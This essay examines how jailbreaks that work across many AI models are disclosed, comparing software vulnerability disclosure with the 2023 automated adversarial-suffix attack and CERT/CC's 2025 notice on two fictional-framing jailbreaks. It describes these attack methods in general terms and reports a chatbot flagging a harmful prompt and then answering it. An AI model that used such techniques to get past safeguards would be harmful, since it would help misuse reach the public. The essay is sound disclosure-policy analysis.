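# Publishing attacks that work across many AI models: disclosure practice and the case for staged release

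## How software flaws are disclosed, and how attacks on AI models differ

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. These safeguards are the safety training, filters, monitoring and account controls that developers use to limit misuse. Some filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. None of these safeguards has held completely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

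Anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide what to release, when, and to whom. The things they could release, called attack artefacts, are the fact that an attack exists, the method, the code, the working prompts and the model's outputs. They can publish all of these at once or use a staged release, which means publishing in steps by date, audience or level of detail.

The decision matters most for attacks with a wide reach, which can be universal, model-agnostic or both. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, such as questions about poisons, fraud and malware, but possibly on only one company's chatbot. A model-agnostic attack works on models from several developers with little or no change, though it may get them to produce nothing worse than insults.

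Attacks carry over between AI models often enough that the people who find them should expect it. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a March 2025 summary of a paper with 34 authors, that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar ones. This is probably because different developers train on much of the same public text, teach refusal by similar methods and put similar filters around their models.

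Software security has dealt with a version of this problem since the 1980s, and most proposals for AI borrow from its usual solution, coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes once there is a fix or an agreed date has passed. Full disclosure means publishing everything about the flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled vulnerability reports for longer than almost any other organisation. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the steps of the coordinated process in order. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies added joint advice for companies, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work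 With Security Researchers* (2026).

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product), usually with a small demonstration that it is real. If the vendor is hard to reach, a third-party coordinator can take the report instead. The vendor should acknowledge the report quickly; CISA suggests two to three business days.

Next, the vendor confirms that the report is accurate and ranks it against the other reports in the queue. Its engineers write and test a fix, and ideally send it to the finder to check that it works. The fix is usually a patch, though changing a setting or disabling a feature may be enough.

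While this goes on, those who know of the flaw observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they do not publish it. The embargo ends with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and what users should do about it. The advisory normally carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same number. Users remain exposed until they install the fix.

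Bug bounties and safe harbours make finders more willing to take part. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, under the company's terms. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. The joint guidance recommends safe harbour wording and warns companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a flaw without telling anyone it existed.

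### The quarrel behind the practice

The institutions that coordinate the disclosure of software flaws came before the rules for it. On 13 December 1988 DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, weeks after a self-replicating program had spread through research and defence computers. DARPA reasoned that computer systems had become too varied for any single organisation to keep all the necessary expertise in-house. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, became a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. It has coordinated disclosures ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

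Many people outside the vendors thought this arrangement was too secretive. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, told Government Technology of "a constant belief" that CERT knew of flaws and told only the vendor. From 1993, people could discuss flaws openly and in full detail on a mailing list called Bugtraq. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that maintained the list, argued for this open approach. He said that secrecy rests on the assumption that the honest finder discovered the flaw first, when attackers may have had the same exploit for months or years. He also observed that exploits kept appearing after flaws were privately reported but before they were patched.

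Rauch conceded that full disclosure puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands, but he thought the benefits were larger. As evidence, he said open discussion had slowed new exploits of buffer overruns, a common programming error, to a trickle. That evidence weakened less than two years later, when the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, held five worms, including Code Red, against the security community. He objected to the publication of step-by-step instructions, which he called blueprints for weapons. The worms did use flaws for which such instructions were widely available, but that doesn't show how many worms there would have been without the instructions. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied the following month in *Bug secrecy vs. full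 disclosure* (2001).

In a January 2007 essay, Schneier explains why secrecy lost ground. Insecure software mostly hurts its users, so a vendor has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw that isn't public. He writes that vendors ignored private reports, dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details, and fixed the flaws once researchers published everything. He considers giving vendors advance notice a sensible refinement, but one that works only while publication remains a credible threat.

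A fixed deadline makes the threat of publication routine. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) presented the rule as a balance between the public's need to know and vendors' need for time. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline, though the period will likely be shorter if a flaw is being actively exploited and will be longer if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

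The better-known deadline is 90 days, set by Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, under the 90-day deadline, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch available to users. This is strong evidence that vendors can move faster, though Project Zero is unusually prominent and acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline.

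From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fixed it in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the fix. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, without the extra 30 days. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She writes that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting a month after the patch to publish protects nobody. They are also more likely to find the flaw themselves during the embargo.

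### When many vendors share a flaw

Most of this history assumes one finder and one vendor. A model-agnostic attack looks more like what security people call a multiparty case. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* divides such cases into two kinds.

In a vertical case, many products contain the same faulty component. One supplier writes the fix, and the other vendors add it to their products. In a horizontal case, many vendors make the same mistake independently, often because a shared standard was faulty or vague, and each has to write its own fix. CERT/CC's example is a set of flaws found in 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, which it still counts among the most complex cases it has coordinated. In another case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps that handled encrypted connections badly, and it dealt with thousands of vendors.

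The main difficulty is timing. The first vendor to finish a patch wants to release it, but FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, warns in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that doing so can reveal the same flaw in competitors' products. Waiting for the slowest vendor is also risky, because each additional party to an embargo could leak the flaw. For large groups, CERT/CC suggests a neutral coordinator and a shorter embargo. According to CERT/CC, coordinators sometimes leave a vendor uninformed because they cannot trust it to cooperate.

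### Where the assumptions hold for AI models

Coordinated disclosure works as well as it does because of certain properties that software flaws tend to have. Attacks on AI models share some of these properties, and which ones often depends on how the developer distributes the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall or update every copy.

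| Assumption | Software flaw | Attack on a hosted model | Attack on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw has a known owner | Usually one vendor, occasionally thousands | One developer per model, so several for a model-agnostic attack | The developer, plus everyone who runs or modifies a copy |
| A fix can be complete | Usually, for a given bug | Rarely; a fix makes the attack harder or less reliable | No; users can remove the safeguards |
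| The fix costs users little | Usually | Depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks | Users can decline the new version |
| Updates reach every copy | Slowly and with gaps | Yes, and quickly | No |
| Using the flaw takes skill | Often, though AI tools are eroding this | Very little, given a working prompt | Very little, given a working prompt or a modified copy |
| People agree on how to score severity | Largely, through a standard score | No | No |

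Someone who finds a jailbreak of one company's model can report it to that company. An attack that works across many models is a horizontal case, meaning that it affects many suppliers and no single one can write a fix for everyone. CERT/CC describes such cases as fortunately rare in software. A small number of developers make the most-used models, so a finder could notify most of them with perhaps a dozen emails, far fewer than a flaw in 23,000 apps would require. CERT/CC itself issued a notice in 2025 on two jailbreaks that affected many companies. It is harder to reach the companies that build general-purpose models into their products, because they often do so without the public knowing and nobody has a full list of who needs the warning. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers tell only one developer or nobody.

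The analogy with software is weakest when it comes to a complete fix. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them, even if the first patch sometimes misses a case, but a model has no faulty lines to correct. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing its purpose. A model's behaviour is also probabilistic, with no clean boundary between exploited and safe, which changes the confirmation step. Reproducing a jailbreak once proves little, so a useful report has to include how often the attack succeeds.

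Safeguards are improving, though unevenly. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. He calls hours-to-break a rough measure. On a single model, safeguards against biological misuse took around five hours to break, while those against other harmful requests took about ten minutes, because the company had concentrated its effort on biology. An embargo on a jailbreak can therefore give the company time to make an attack harder, but not to eliminate the flaw, so a finder who promises silence "until it is fixed" may never be free to publish.

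Software practice has some precedent for flaws this deep. Project Zero extended its deadline from 90 days to 216 for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, but it still set a deadline. Under its new policy, the publication date no longer depends on whether a bug is fixed, partly because arguing with vendors about this took so much time. A rule based only on time suits jailbreaks better than the one it replaced.

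Most software patches block attackers without making the software worse for other users. There are exceptions, and FIRST's guidelines accept stopgaps that temporarily degrade a service. With a classifier, the harm to other users can be permanent, because tuning it to catch more attacks also makes it block more honest questions from chemistry students and security engineers. A developer can therefore have a good reason to leave a reported jailbreak partly open, while a software vendor withholding a finished patch has no such reason. A developer can also use this tradeoff as an excuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is the real reason.

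Fixes reach users more easily with hosted models than with ordinary software. A fix for a component of Android historically had to pass from the component's author to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the network operator, before it reached a phone. The developer of a hosted model only has to change its own servers. It also doesn't release a patch that attackers could study, a risk that was Silvanovich's main reason for dropping the extra month. However, outsiders cannot easily check the fix. Users often do not know which version they are talking to, and Cattell and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce the original problem after a repair, so developers can easily fix flaws without disclosing them.

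With open-weight models, by contrast, old copies stay in circulation whatever the developer does, and people who hold the weights can, as Davies says, remove the guardrails altogether. Where anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable open model, a published jailbreak for that model provides little uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a tool beyond what other available tools already allow.

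Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws, with demonstration code, by arguing that its reports are far from usable attacks. It says a report typically covers only one of the several steps in an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. It also says that opportunistic attackers wait for disclosures that need only a little more work. A working jailbreak prompt is that kind of disclosure, since using it may only require copying and pasting. Davies's ten-minute break used a public attack, which shows how much time a published technique can save even experts.

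The argument does carry over to a description of the general idea, which leaves an attacker with work to do, and to the bare finding, which leaves nearly all of it. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it named the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after each report but withheld the technical details (Willis, 2025). The team reasoned that all complex software has flaws, so hearing of one more helps attackers very little. If every model tested so far has been broken, hearing that some model has a jailbreak also helps them very little. But as AI tools improve, it is getting easier to turn a description into a working attack, at least in software, and there is no obvious reason why jailbreaks would be different.

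Software has an agreed severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns a flaw's characteristics into a number. Cattell and colleagues found no classification of harms from AI models that the whole field accepted, and a first severity scale for jailbreaks arrived only in 2026. They take some comfort from the history of software, where the CVE catalogue began in 1999 and its companion systems for naming weaknesses and scoring them followed only in the mid-2000s.

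Silvanovich doubts that a flaw's severity should affect its publication date, because severity has no bearing on whether attackers will find the flaw. That position works for Project Zero because it reports only flaws with substantial security impact. People who find jailbreaks don't apply that filter, and their reports range from rude jokes to help with biological weapons. A single deadline would be too long for the mildest jailbreaks or too short for the most dangerous ones.

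## The 2023 automated attack published with its code

The best-known attack that works across many models came out on 27 July 2023, before anyone had agreed on deadlines or severity scores for jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could use open-weight models to generate strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, often got commercial chatbots to answer it too.

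The attack was also universal, though it worked much better on some products than on others. The researchers tried several strings in turn and got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to comply with 87% of their harmful requests, and GPT-4 and an older version of Anthropic's Claude to comply with about half. They succeeded only about 2% of the time against Claude 2, then the newest version.

People had been writing jailbreaks by hand for months before the 2023 attack, which used a program that could produce as many as anyone wanted. The researchers released nearly all of the attack, even though it affected several companies at once and had no known fix.

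### What the researchers released

According to the paper, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. The paper gives no date, but Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so those three companies had a few days' warning at most, far less than CERT/CC or Project Zero would have given them.

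Notice was less useful to Meta because its Llama 2 model was open-weight. The paper lists no other recipients, although the attack also worked on smaller open models such as Pythia and Falcon.

The researchers then published almost everything on the same day. The paper explains the method in full, links to the code and introduces AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. The finding also got a website, a press announcement (Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*) and a story in the Times, so it reached far more people than a technical paper normally would.

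Zou and colleagues were more careful with the model outputs and the working strings. On the website, they say they chose example outputs vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm. They printed some of the strings and, according to Metz, held back others to prevent widespread misuse.

Holding back those strings probably didn't protect much. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the Times that people could make as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time, and the code for doing so was public. Running the code takes some skill and a suitable computer, so withholding the strings may have delayed the least able users, though they could still copy the strings that the researchers printed.

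### The reasons they gave

Zou and colleagues knew the release was risky, but they explain on the website why they thought it right to disclose the research "in full". They argued that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any dedicated team seeking to misuse language models would have found them eventually. Hand-written jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so the researchers expected theirs to add little harm "for the time being", in the paper's words. They thought the risk would grow as people let AI systems act on their own, and they hoped to make that danger clear.

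They also doubted that companies could ever fully patch the flaw, since researchers had spent about ten years failing to solve a similar problem in image recognition. Nobody knew how to write a fix, which weakens the case for a long embargo, although they didn't give this as a reason for the short notice.

### What the companies fixed

On the day *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* was published, the programmer Willison tried one of its printed strings on ChatGPT, and it worked. A few days' notice had not been enough to block even the examples in the paper, at least on the version of ChatGPT he used.

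WIRED reported the following week that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the exploits described in the paper. None of them had found a way to stop this type of attack in general. Kolter sent the magazine some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said he and his colleagues had thousands of them.

The companies publicly promised further work but gave no dates. OpenAI mentioned looking for unusual patterns of activity, Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails, and Anthropic said it was experimenting with stronger models and extra layers of defence. In the statements that the Times and WIRED printed, no company objected to the publication or the short notice, and OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure.

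Like an antivirus program that recognises one known virus, the companies' response protects against people who copy the published example but not against new variants. That protection was still worth having on the first day. The companies seem to have needed about a week, so two weeks' notice would probably have been enough and would have done the researchers very little harm.

It is much less clear that waiting 90 days would have achieved more than waiting two weeks. Anthropic published its main defence against universal jailbreaks in early 2025, about a year and a half after the attack. An embargo long enough to cover that work would have kept the attack from the public and other researchers while more and more people came to rely on chatbots. Publication may also have made the work happen sooner. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also did research at Google,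 told the Times that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails. This pressure is weaker than the kind Schneier described in software, because an AI company in 2023 could only pay for research and hope that it worked.

### Would others have found it anyway?

The claim that any dedicated team would have found the attack is central to the researchers' case for publishing it, and their paper contains evidence both for and against that claim.

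In one test on a small open model, Zou and colleagues compared their method with three earlier automated ones. Two of the earlier methods never succeeded and the best succeeded 25% of the time, while the new method reached 88%. In June 2023, a paper led by Nicholas Carlini had reported that automated search could not reliably break the safety training of language models. Carlini is also listed as an author on the current version of Zou and colleagues' July paper. Since specialists had failed at this only a month earlier, it's hard to call the attack obvious.

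On the other hand, the new method is a small modification of the one that scored 25%, and the researchers call it a simple extension. Several groups were already working on the problem. The researchers suggest that nobody had managed this before because earlier work had concentrated on fooling simpler systems that sort text into categories. Language models powerful enough to be worth attacking in this way had only just appeared. If that is right, the attack had gone undiscovered because the target was new, and somebody else would probably have found it within months or a year or two.

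So the claim is plausible, but "ultimately" gives no estimate of when the discovery would have come. Even a six-month head start could have helped defenders if they had a way to use it, but in this case they mostly didn't.

The claim is also a weaker justification for releasing the code than for releasing the method. A dedicated team could have rebuilt the attack from the paper, or perhaps invented it, but many people who could have done neither could run a finished program. Arguing that the attack is simple also weakens the argument that researchers need the code. If the method is easy to implement, honest researchers can write their own code, and withholding it is only a small inconvenience. If withholding it would seriously hinder them, it would hinder attackers too.

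A reasonable answer is that researchers need to use the same code. Two laboratories that write their own versions of an attack may get different success rates, and then nobody can tell which defence is better. That is a good reason to share the code among researchers, but not necessarily with everyone else.

The claim that the release would add little harm is better supported, at least for 2023. WIRED described the outputs as fairly generic and not apparently harmful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the magazine that it was already too late to keep AI capabilities from bad actors, and that people should work on protecting likely targets, such as social networks. But according to the project website, hand-written jailbreaks take a lot of effort and are often easy to patch, while the new method can produce a virtually unlimited number. That would help attackers substantially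 if a chatbot had dangerous capabilities. The claim therefore depended on the chatbots of 2023 having few such capabilities, and it has to be checked again for every new generation of models.

### What other researchers did with it

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records 3,836 stars and 519 forks for the code on GitHub. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy, so these counts measure interest more than use. They also don't show whether the people who starred or copied the code were defenders or criminals.

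In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues credit their 2023 paper with "sparking a gold rush" of research on both jailbreaks and defences. They are judging their own work, but later research supports the claim, at least for attacks. *Claudini* (March 2026), which describes an AI agent that invents new attacks, compared its results with more than 30 existing methods.

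Some follow-up work made the attack stronger or showed that it worked more widely. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) calls the 2023 method one of the most popular automated jailbreaks and reports that its strings transfer to other requests and models more readily than expected. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) extended the attack to an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, larger than any it had broken before. It also found that a common automatic method of scoring these attacks consistently overstates their success. Researchers find errors like this more easily when they can run the attack themselves.

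Other researchers use the method as a baseline for measuring newer techniques. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports that the 2023 method scored zero against one of Meta's Llama 3 models when each attack had an hour of computing time, but warns that the older method may need longer.

Defenders have also used the 2023 attack to test their ideas. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an attempt to find and remove the parts of a model that produce harmful answers. The researchers ran the attack on a small Llama model before and after the removal. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the average score on new requests fell from 0.28 to 0.002. A test like this needs an attack that works on the original model, because otherwise there is nothing for the defence to prevent.

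*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the JailbreakBench benchmark, describes training on jailbreak strings as a promising way to make models more robust.

Most of these uses required a working attack and not just an announcement of the finding, but it is not clear that the attack had to be public. Nearly all the users were researchers, and Zou and colleagues could in principle have given them the code on request. This would have meant deciding who counted as a researcher, and it would probably have excluded some students and people outside well-known institutions. Nobody tried it, so there is no way to know how much of the later research would still have been done if people had needed to request the code.

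### How the attack fares against current safeguards

The 2023 attack alarmed people because strings made on a small open model also worked on commercial chatbots. Such transfer has become much harder, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes it as weak in current versions of the method.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a related attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The paper adapted the 2023 method to this setting and found that attacks built on small open models did not work on OpenAI's GPT-5. A different automated attack, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and 30% with four. This suggests that GPT-5 resists attacks borrowed from other models much better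 than it resists automated attacks in general. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these numbers are somewhat dated.

A hosted chatbot in 2026 also has protections beyond the model's own training. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* notes that companies may combine filters with automated monitoring, limits on how often people can send requests, and human review, but its experiments covered only filters. Success rates from academic tests may therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a real product.

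In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks in the 2023 paper. He cited the company's Constitutional Classifiers as the most relevant work he knew of. They check an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through, so an attack that gets the model to comply can still fail. He noted that Anthropic still claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model.

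Zou and colleagues had expected little from this kind of defence. They wrote that detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition, because attackers could fool the detector and the model together about as easily as the model alone. Classifiers for chatbots seem to have done better so far, at least on the subjects companies care about most. Even on those subjects, the safeguards that Davies's team tested did not stop every attack.

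Open-weight models are less protected, though results vary. The 2023 attack got two of Alibaba's Qwen models to comply, but their answers were irrelevant, such as a list of Marvel characters or fitness tips. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The result in *Claudini* is more worrying. Its AI agent designed attacks that succeeded against an open-weight safety model from OpenAI on up to 80% of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

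The 2023 code is a poor tool for attacking today's leading hosted chatbots. It can still work on some open-weight models, but it adds little to what an attacker could already do with them. Newer attacks derived from it are a more serious concern, especially now that AI agents can design them.

### Is open code still the norm?

It was already common for academic researchers to publish attack code without telling companies first. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. None reported following coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. About two thirds had released usable code. The other 36% had no code, a broken link or a link to an empty page.

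These figures need some care because the sample includes papers on defences, and many of the attacks were on older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, where there was often no obvious company to warn. The sample also leaves out work that had not been peer reviewed, including the 2023 paper. Still, Zou and colleagues were ahead of common practice in giving companies any notice. Lent and colleagues count the missing code as a failing, because defenders who have to rebuild an attack lose time that attackers can use.

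Researchers still normally publish the code for jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* says that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is public, and *Claudini* comes with all of its attacks and its testing code. In the related field of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that 27 papers released their source code or prompts and 27 withheld them.

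Some researchers now give companies much more notice but still release just as much material. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its researchers contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. The paper appeared in June, with a database of attack features and prompt templates for anyone who wants to reproduce the work. Disclosure was still under way when the researchers submitted the paper, so they did not wait for a fix.

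Exceptions include *ADVERSA* (2026), which withholds its successful prompts, and the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, which limits its prompts and code to trusted reviewers. But withholding code alone is becoming less effective. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working programs, and acknowledges that this could make misuse easier. In 2023, someone with only the paper by Zou and colleagues would have had to write the program themselves, so keeping back only the code would have withheld much more then than it does now.

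## The 2025 CERT/CC notice on two jailbreaks affecting many companies

On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice on two jailbreaks that worked on most of the best-known chatbots. It handled them much as it would a software flaw. Most of the affected companies got seven weeks' warning, compared with a few days at most for the 2023 attack. CERT/CC released no prompts, code or model outputs.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) gives much less information about what the companies did next. It includes a statement from only one of the seven companies CERT/CC contacted, and it does not show whether either jailbreak stopped working.

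### How the reports reached CERT/CC

CERT/CC had already handled some AI cases by then, and in August 2024 it had published a paper about them, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*.

In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar, the researcher behind one of the two jailbreaks, found a different jailbreak that confused ChatGPT about what period of history it was in. SC Media reports that he first went to CERT/CC, using its online reporting system, after he tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly.

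CERT/CC tested that jailbreak and got it to work several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the prompt and flagged it as violating the usage policies, then answered it anyway.

In its notice of 30 January 2025, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. It included a statement from OpenAI, which thanked Kuszmar and said it was always working to make its models more robust but didn't mention any particular fix. CERT/CC describes its tests of the jailbreak but no test of the mitigation, so readers can't check from the notice whether the mitigation worked.

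Even so, going through a coordinator helped. Kuszmar had made no progress on his own, but within about three months of his discovery, OpenAI had responded and the public knew about the problem.

### Who got a warning, and when

Kuszmar (whose name the April notice misspells) also reported the first of the two jailbreaks in VU#667211. This jailbreak, which he called Inception, hides harmful requests inside a fictional scenario. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which exploits the fact that chatbots will discuss their own refusals. According to CERT/CC, both worked on many products with almost identical wording.

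| Company | Product | Jailbreaks listed | CERT/CC told the company on | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Both | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | Both | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Google | Gemini | Both | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | Mistral's chatbot | Both | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Both | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
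| Meta | Meta AI | Inception only | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | Both | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Both | No date given | Unknown | None |

Five companies got slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days. Meta got a week less than that and X got 17 days, and the notice doesn't explain why. When all companies share one publication date, a company that the coordinator contacts late has less time.

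That probably did little damage here. In 2023 the companies seem to have needed about a week to block the strings that researchers had printed, so 17 days should have been enough to block the reported prompts. Neither 17 nor 50 days would have been enough to make a model generally harder to jailbreak.

The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot under both jailbreaks but does not record CERT/CC notifying Microsoft. OpenAI, whose models Copilot used, may have told Microsoft, or CERT/CC may have done so without recording it in the notice. If a company that large can be missing from the record, smaller companies that build on someone else's model are even less likely to get a warning.

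The warnings also couldn't reach everyone running an affected model. Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek release open-weight models, and the notice covers only the companies' own services.

### What the public learned

CERT/CC described the idea behind each jailbreak in a few sentences and left out the prompts. The Hacker News (2025) repeated those descriptions to a wider audience the following week.

This was a form of staged release, but it held back less than it might seem. The 2023 attack needed a program, but people write these jailbreaks by hand. Once they know the idea, most of the remaining work is finding the right wording, which takes more patience than skill. Still, CERT/CC would have struggled to be vaguer, because people who run other chatbots needed some idea of what to test for.

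CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". It added that they could help someone get instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware, and that the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. It didn't explain why it considered the severity low. Its database record for the two jailbreaks has no severity score or CVE identifier.

The "low" rating is defensible by the standards of ordinary software flaws, since neither jailbreak gives an attacker access to anyone else's computer. But readers can learn little from it about how harmful the answers were, which matters more with a chatbot. By the same standards, a jailbreak that produces a crude phishing email and one that gives real help with a weapon could both be rated "low".

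CERT/CC also warned that attackers could hide their activity behind a legitimate service, which is a less convincing risk. A visit to a chatbot does look ordinary on a victim's network, but the company running the chatbot can see the conversation and ban the account. An attacker who wanted privacy would do better with an open-weight model on their own computer.

Users could do nothing about the jailbreaks, because only the companies could change their services. Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It didn't name these companies, describe the changes or report any test of them. Further down the page, it said it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X.

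These two passages are hard to reconcile. Perhaps some companies replied informally and didn't want their words printed, or perhaps nobody updated the individual entries. Either way, Gemini and Claude users can't learn from the notice whether Google or Anthropic did anything.

In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered journalists' questions within about a week. That year's attack got far more publicity than the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice, a short technical page that included no prompts. The companies may have kept quiet in 2025 because nobody was pressing them, as Schneier would have predicted, or because they saw two more hand-written jailbreaks as routine.

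### DeepSeek's objection

DeepSeek was the exception, and it disagreed with the report. The example it received apparently showed its chatbot revealing "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It considered the reported problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the architecture.

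DeepSeek is probably right about the supposed leak. Chatbots often invent plausible text when asked about their own workings, and only the company could compare the output with the real instructions. This also means outsiders can't verify its claim.

DeepSeek conceded the main point about the jailbreak, since a traditional jailbreak is by definition a way around security restrictions. Yet its entry in the notice is marked "Not Affected" by Inception, although CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected companies higher up the page. The label probably means that DeepSeek didn't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability, not that the jailbreak had failed.

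This confusion is worse in CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the notice, which can label a company only as affected or not affected. DeepSeek is the only company with a label, so a program reading the file would find one company safe from Inception and none vulnerable to it.

CERT/CC took the opposite view of the cause and called the jailbreaks evidence of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems", because the same wording worked nearly everywhere. This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but it isn't evidence about their architecture, since similar training could produce the same weakness in models with quite different designs. CERT/CC and DeepSeek could therefore both be right.

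The label still matters because a software vendor that accepts it has a vulnerability is under pressure to fix it and tell people when it has done so. A company that treats the report as just another jailbreak can promise general improvement, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's definition is a poor way to decide which reports need a specific answer, because most jailbreaks would count as ordinary under it, including ones that get a model to give serious help with weapons.

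### Other researchers that spring

HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, instead announced a technique on its own blog. The post, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, appeared on 24 April 2025, the day before CERT/CC's notice. Publishing this way is quick and gets attention, but HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. CERT/CC's notice, despite its gaps, also provides a neutral record of who was told what and when, which a company's blog doesn't.

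Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel contacted developers directly about a universal jailbreak. Their May 2025 paper, *Dark LLMs* (Fire et al., 2025), reports that it worked on several leading models even though the main idea had been online for more than seven months. The researchers told the Guardian that the companies' response was "underwhelming". Some companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounties.

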